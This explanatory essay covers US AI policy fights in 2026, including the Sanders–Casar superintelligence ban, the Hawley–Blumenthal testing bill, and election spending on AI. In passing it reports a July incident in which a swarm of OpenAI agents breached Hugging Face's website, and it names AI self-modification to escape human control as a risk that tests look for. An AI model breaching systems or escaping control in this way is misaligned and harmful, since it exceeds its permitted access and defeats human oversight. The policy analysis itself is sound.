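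Congress had not passed any of these bills by early December 2026. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive November's elections, though the new Congress might produce a federal standard.

### Sanders and Bannon at the Pro-Human Assembly

The Future of Life Institute brought the left and right wings together in Washington on September 15, 2026, for a day-long conference called the Pro-Human Assembly. The weekend before, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay promising to rein in development of the most advanced systems. *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026) reports that he cited AI's growing ability to improve itself and a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents breached the website of Hugging Face, another AI company. Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly endorsed the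 essay.

Steve Bannon spoke after Bernie Sanders and praised the senator for "a great job of summarizing the risk". Both men attacked the power of AI billionaires. Bannon said the companies wanted to keep the gains while the public carried the risk, including the cost of any bailout.

Sanders and Bannon disagreed about who should act. Sanders asked Congress to legislate. Bannon thought legislation would be "enormously complicated and take a while", and wanted Trump to use his executive powers instead. A president can act within days, but only under powers that Congress has already granted, and the next president can reverse the order. Both plans depended on Trump, who had dismissed fears of AI as a hoax the day before. Sanders's bill would need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

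Sanders and Bannon were even further apart on China, a subject the Declaration avoids. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with President Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI, Curi (2026) reported in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*. Bannon wanted to "quarantine" American AI from the Chinese Communist Party and cut off its chip supply. A government could try to do both, as the United States did when it restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union and signed arms treaties with it. But China has less reason to agree to a pause with a country that is trying to cripple its AI industry.

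### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Eight days later, Sanders and Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the bill Sanders had promised. Casar is a Democrat and Sanders is an independent who sits with the Democrats, so neither lead sponsor is a Republican. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that some current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI.

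The bill combines several restrictions, and they would last for different lengths of time.

| Provision | What it covers | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | AI that exceeds human performance in most domains, or that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment | Permanently |
| Ban on "precursor" traits | AI with any one of six listed abilities | No end date reported |
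| Pause | AI trained with 10²⁵ or more operations | Until a new department has its staff and rules |
| Approval | Advanced AI after the pause | Permanently |

The sponsors seem to have narrowed the first definition before they introduced the bill. Sanders and Casar's summary from early September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The later version requires a system to do better than humans, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. The summary doesn't specify whether systems are compared with an average adult or a leading expert, which would greatly affect which systems qualify. A regulator would also find it hard to prove that a system could overthrow humanity without running a dangerous test.

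The pause uses a simpler measure, a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. A company with 10,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach it in about a month. Outside estimates put GPT-4, released in 2023, slightly above the threshold, and the EU's AI Act uses the same figure to identify general-purpose models that may pose systemic risks. The pause would therefore affect every leading developer.

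The pause would last until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence wrote safety rules. Companies would then need a federal charter. They would have to submit their plans before developing an advanced system and get approval before releasing it. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

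This arrangement would make the sponsors rely on a president they do not trust. Trump opposes a pause, but he could prolong it for years by failing to staff the department. He could also end it quickly by appointing people who would write weak rules.

### Objections to the ban

Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) makes the most specific criticism. The bill would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one precursor trait, such as the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. When the sponsors introduced the bill, they said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". By that description, the ban would cover products already in use. It would also apply to people who broke it recklessly, without intending to.

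The criticism is strong. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Casar told reporters the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. But if a hospital's software team used a coding model that can also do AI research, the hospital would, on a literal reading of the bill, be deploying a banned system. Supporters could answer that this ability is the danger and that companies could remove it under the new department's supervision. They would still need to show that a company can remove it without ruining the model for ordinary programming.

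Other critics object to the scale of the bill. From the right, The Patriot Post's *Sanders Wants to Criminalize AI* (2026) calls AI a convenient excuse for greater government control. The researcher Gary Marcus has wanted a federal AI agency since at least 2023 and could accept a pause of several years, but in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) he opposes a ban that is both permanent and unilateral. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted something "more measured".

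Steinhauser's response matters because he is the kind of ally the bill needs. The sponsors made the bill easier for him to support, since their summary has none of the conditions on jobs, subsidies and wealth that Sanders put into his data-centre moratorium. But a conservative would still have to accept a new cabinet department.

In November, Casar called for a smaller measure, a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement (AI that repeatedly designs better AI), which he thought some Republicans might support. The day before he first posted the idea, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks. It attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's own use of AI in research.

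A shorter bill would have fewer clauses for people to reject, but it would be no easier to draft. Reason points out that the September bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it. Casar would also have to decide how much of the work humans must still do, which the Declaration's ban on self-improving systems leaves open.

### The Hawley–Blumenthal proposal

Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill on the same dangers a year before Sanders and Casar did. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy, which also runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. Developers would have to take part before deploying an advanced AI system, or pay at least $1 million a day. The bill applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold in the Sanders–Casar pause. A company training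 on 10,000 chips would need nearly ten months to reach it.

The testers would look for much the same things that Sanders and Casar want to ban. Legisletter's *S. 2938* describes a programme that must assess systems able to work alone for long periods, match or exceed human cognition in most domains, and perhaps modify themselves to escape human control. The department would also have to propose a permanent oversight system, including continuous monitoring of the hardware and cloud computing that developers use.

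The two parties can agree on a test more easily than on a ban, because people who disagree about the danger can all want better evidence. This is close to an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people support the same policy without agreeing on the principles behind it. The disagreement will return when a model fails the test, because officials must then decide how large a risk to accept and what the country should give up to avoid it.

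The idea has spread among Republicans. In December 2025 Sen. Blackburn's office published an outline of a federal AI bill that included a testing programme with the same name and in the same department as the one in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. The programme would collect data on incidents such as loss of control. Bannon's allies have asked Trump to make testing compulsory, and Amodei has called for outside audits. Yet by June 2026 the Senate had neither debated the Hawley–Blumenthal bill on the floor nor voted on it, although it was the proposal with the widest support across the parties.

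### China, Johnson and Trump

House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, gave the main argument against acting quickly. "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us," he told CNN in September, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026). He said Congress would lose the race if it rushed into an emergency session, and that companies should be responsible for policing safety. A few days later he acknowledged that lawmakers would "potentially" need guardrails, but said these would take time.

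Johnson's argument is about halts, so it is strongest against the Sanders–Casar pause and much weaker against testing. If American companies lead by some months, a test that delays a release by a few weeks would not erase that lead, but a pause of several years might. Trump told the United Nations that month that the United States was ahead "by a lot", which, if true, leaves more time for safety checks.

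Sanders answered with the example of Ronald Reagan, who negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev despite opposing communism. The example shows that rivals can agree to limit a dangerous technology, but the treaty depended on each side being able to check the other's missiles. A government can hide a training run more easily than a missile base, although very large data centres are hard to conceal. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has called for an agreement with China on inspections and basic safety standards. The two countries would need such an agreement before they could trust each other to pause.

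Trump's statements on AI changed through the autumn. On September 13 he told reporters "we can put guardrails", but complained that "negative forces" were raising the subject. The next day he called the fear of AI a hoax, and on September 22 he attacked a "globalist scheme to control" the technology. On October 4 he set up a "Super Intelligence Force" led by his director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country far behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). But on November 19 he told foreign leaders "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

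Trump has become more willing to admit that AI carries risks, but hardly more willing to sign a law about them. Londono (2026) concludes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that only light regulation can survive a presidential veto. Londono writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that would prefer light regulation anyway, but the point about the veto holds. An override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes, and Democrats will control both chambers from January with far fewer seats than that. They could attach AI rules to a defence or budget bill that Trump wants to sign, a tactic that supporters of preemption also tried.

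### Did AI change any votes?

The clearest test of AI as an election issue was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. One of the eight candidates was Alex Bores, a state legislator who wrote the RAISE Act, New York's safety law for developers of the largest AI models. Groups that favour AI safety rules spent $21.3 million to help him, according to Gage, and a group linked to the industry spent $8.2 million to defeat him. Micah Lasher won by 39% to 35%.

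Gage thinks the result shows the limits of AI money, since the safety side outspent the industry by 2.6 to 1 and lost. But former mayor Michael Bloomberg also gave about $10 million to a group supporting Lasher, who used to work for him, for reasons with no obvious connection to AI. Including that money narrows the gap to roughly $21 million against $18 million. The race was also a Democratic primary, so it provides no evidence about Republicans, and nobody can tell how Bores would have done without his AI law or the money it attracted.

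Campaign spending does not measure public concern either. Leading the Future, one of the industry's largest political groups, has disclosed $75.8 million, and 99% of it came from four people and one company. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. Meta's network has more than $110 million. On the other side, two former members of Congress, one from each party, run Public First Action, but its only disclosed donor is Anthropic, which gave $20 million. Gage calculates that less than 2% of the money on AI came from outside the industry. Much of the fight was therefore between companies with different views of regulation.

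Smith writes that AI was rarely the main issue in campaigns for November's general election. Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the election, and she thinks the market was reacting to the new Congress. The fall may reflect what investors expect from the Democrats, but it isn't evidence that voters chose them because of AI.

Voters did act on AI when they could vote on part of it separately, approving nearly all of November's ballot measures restricting data centres. Someone voting for a senator has to weigh AI against abortion, taxes and everything else, and few people rank AI near the top. A ballot measure lets them decide one issue alone. Data centres are also a local concern. Gage cites a summer poll in which 61% of voters opposed a data centre near where they live and only 14% supported one, with majorities of both parties opposed. These votes are weaker evidence of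 concern about superintelligence, since a person can oppose a data centre because of noise and higher electricity bills without fearing the AI it runs.

### What gained sponsors and what became law

Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026 (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Sorting the main ones by type shows how wide the gap is between the bills members sponsor and the laws Congress passes.

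| Type of rule | Federal proposals and lead sponsors | Examples that became law |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Reports on AI layoffs: Hawley (R) and Mark Warner (D) | California and New York rules for developers of the largest models |
| Testing | Tests before deployment: Hawley (R) and Blumenthal (D). Audits: Obernolte (R) and Trahan (D) | A California law calling for independent oversight of AI companies |
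| Liability | Product liability for AI: Dick Durbin (D) and Hawley (R) | California's right to sue over companion chatbots |
| Bans | Superintelligence: Sanders (I) and Casar (D) | A federal ban on sexual deepfakes, and state bans on AI personhood |
| Data-centre costs | Moratorium: Sanders (I) and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez (D) | Local moratoriums and ballot measures |

Finding a sponsor from each party is fairly easy. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists a bill on fraudulent online advertisements from Daniel Meuser, a Republican, and Ruben Gallego, a Democrat. The bill was still listed as "introduced" in August. Hawley is part of three of the partnerships in the table, so some of this agreement depends on one unusually active senator. The two proposals without a Republican lead sponsor would stop the most activity.

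The federal parties may be closer on data-centre costs than the moratorium bill suggests. In September the House scheduled a vote on the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would protect households from rises in energy costs caused by data centres. Hawley and Sanders both want this, and it doesn't require anyone to stop building.

The federal exception is the Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025. It makes it a crime to publish sexual images of a person without consent, including AI fakes, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Ted Cruz sponsored it with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, shortly before he tried to suspend the states' own AI rules. Civil liberties groups warned that people would abuse the removal process to censor lawful speech. But the victims were easy to identify, Melania Trump campaigned for the bill, and several large technology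 companies supported it. A law on testing or liability would lack most of those advantages.

Nearly everything else in the table's last column is state or local law, and much of it comes from places that Democrats govern. Cappelletti reported in September that Governor Newsom had ordered officials to speed up California's oversight law while Congress was still arguing. Preemption matters so much to people who disagree about the rest of AI policy because, if Congress overrode the states before agreeing on its own rules, it would cancel many of the laws that AI's critics have passed.
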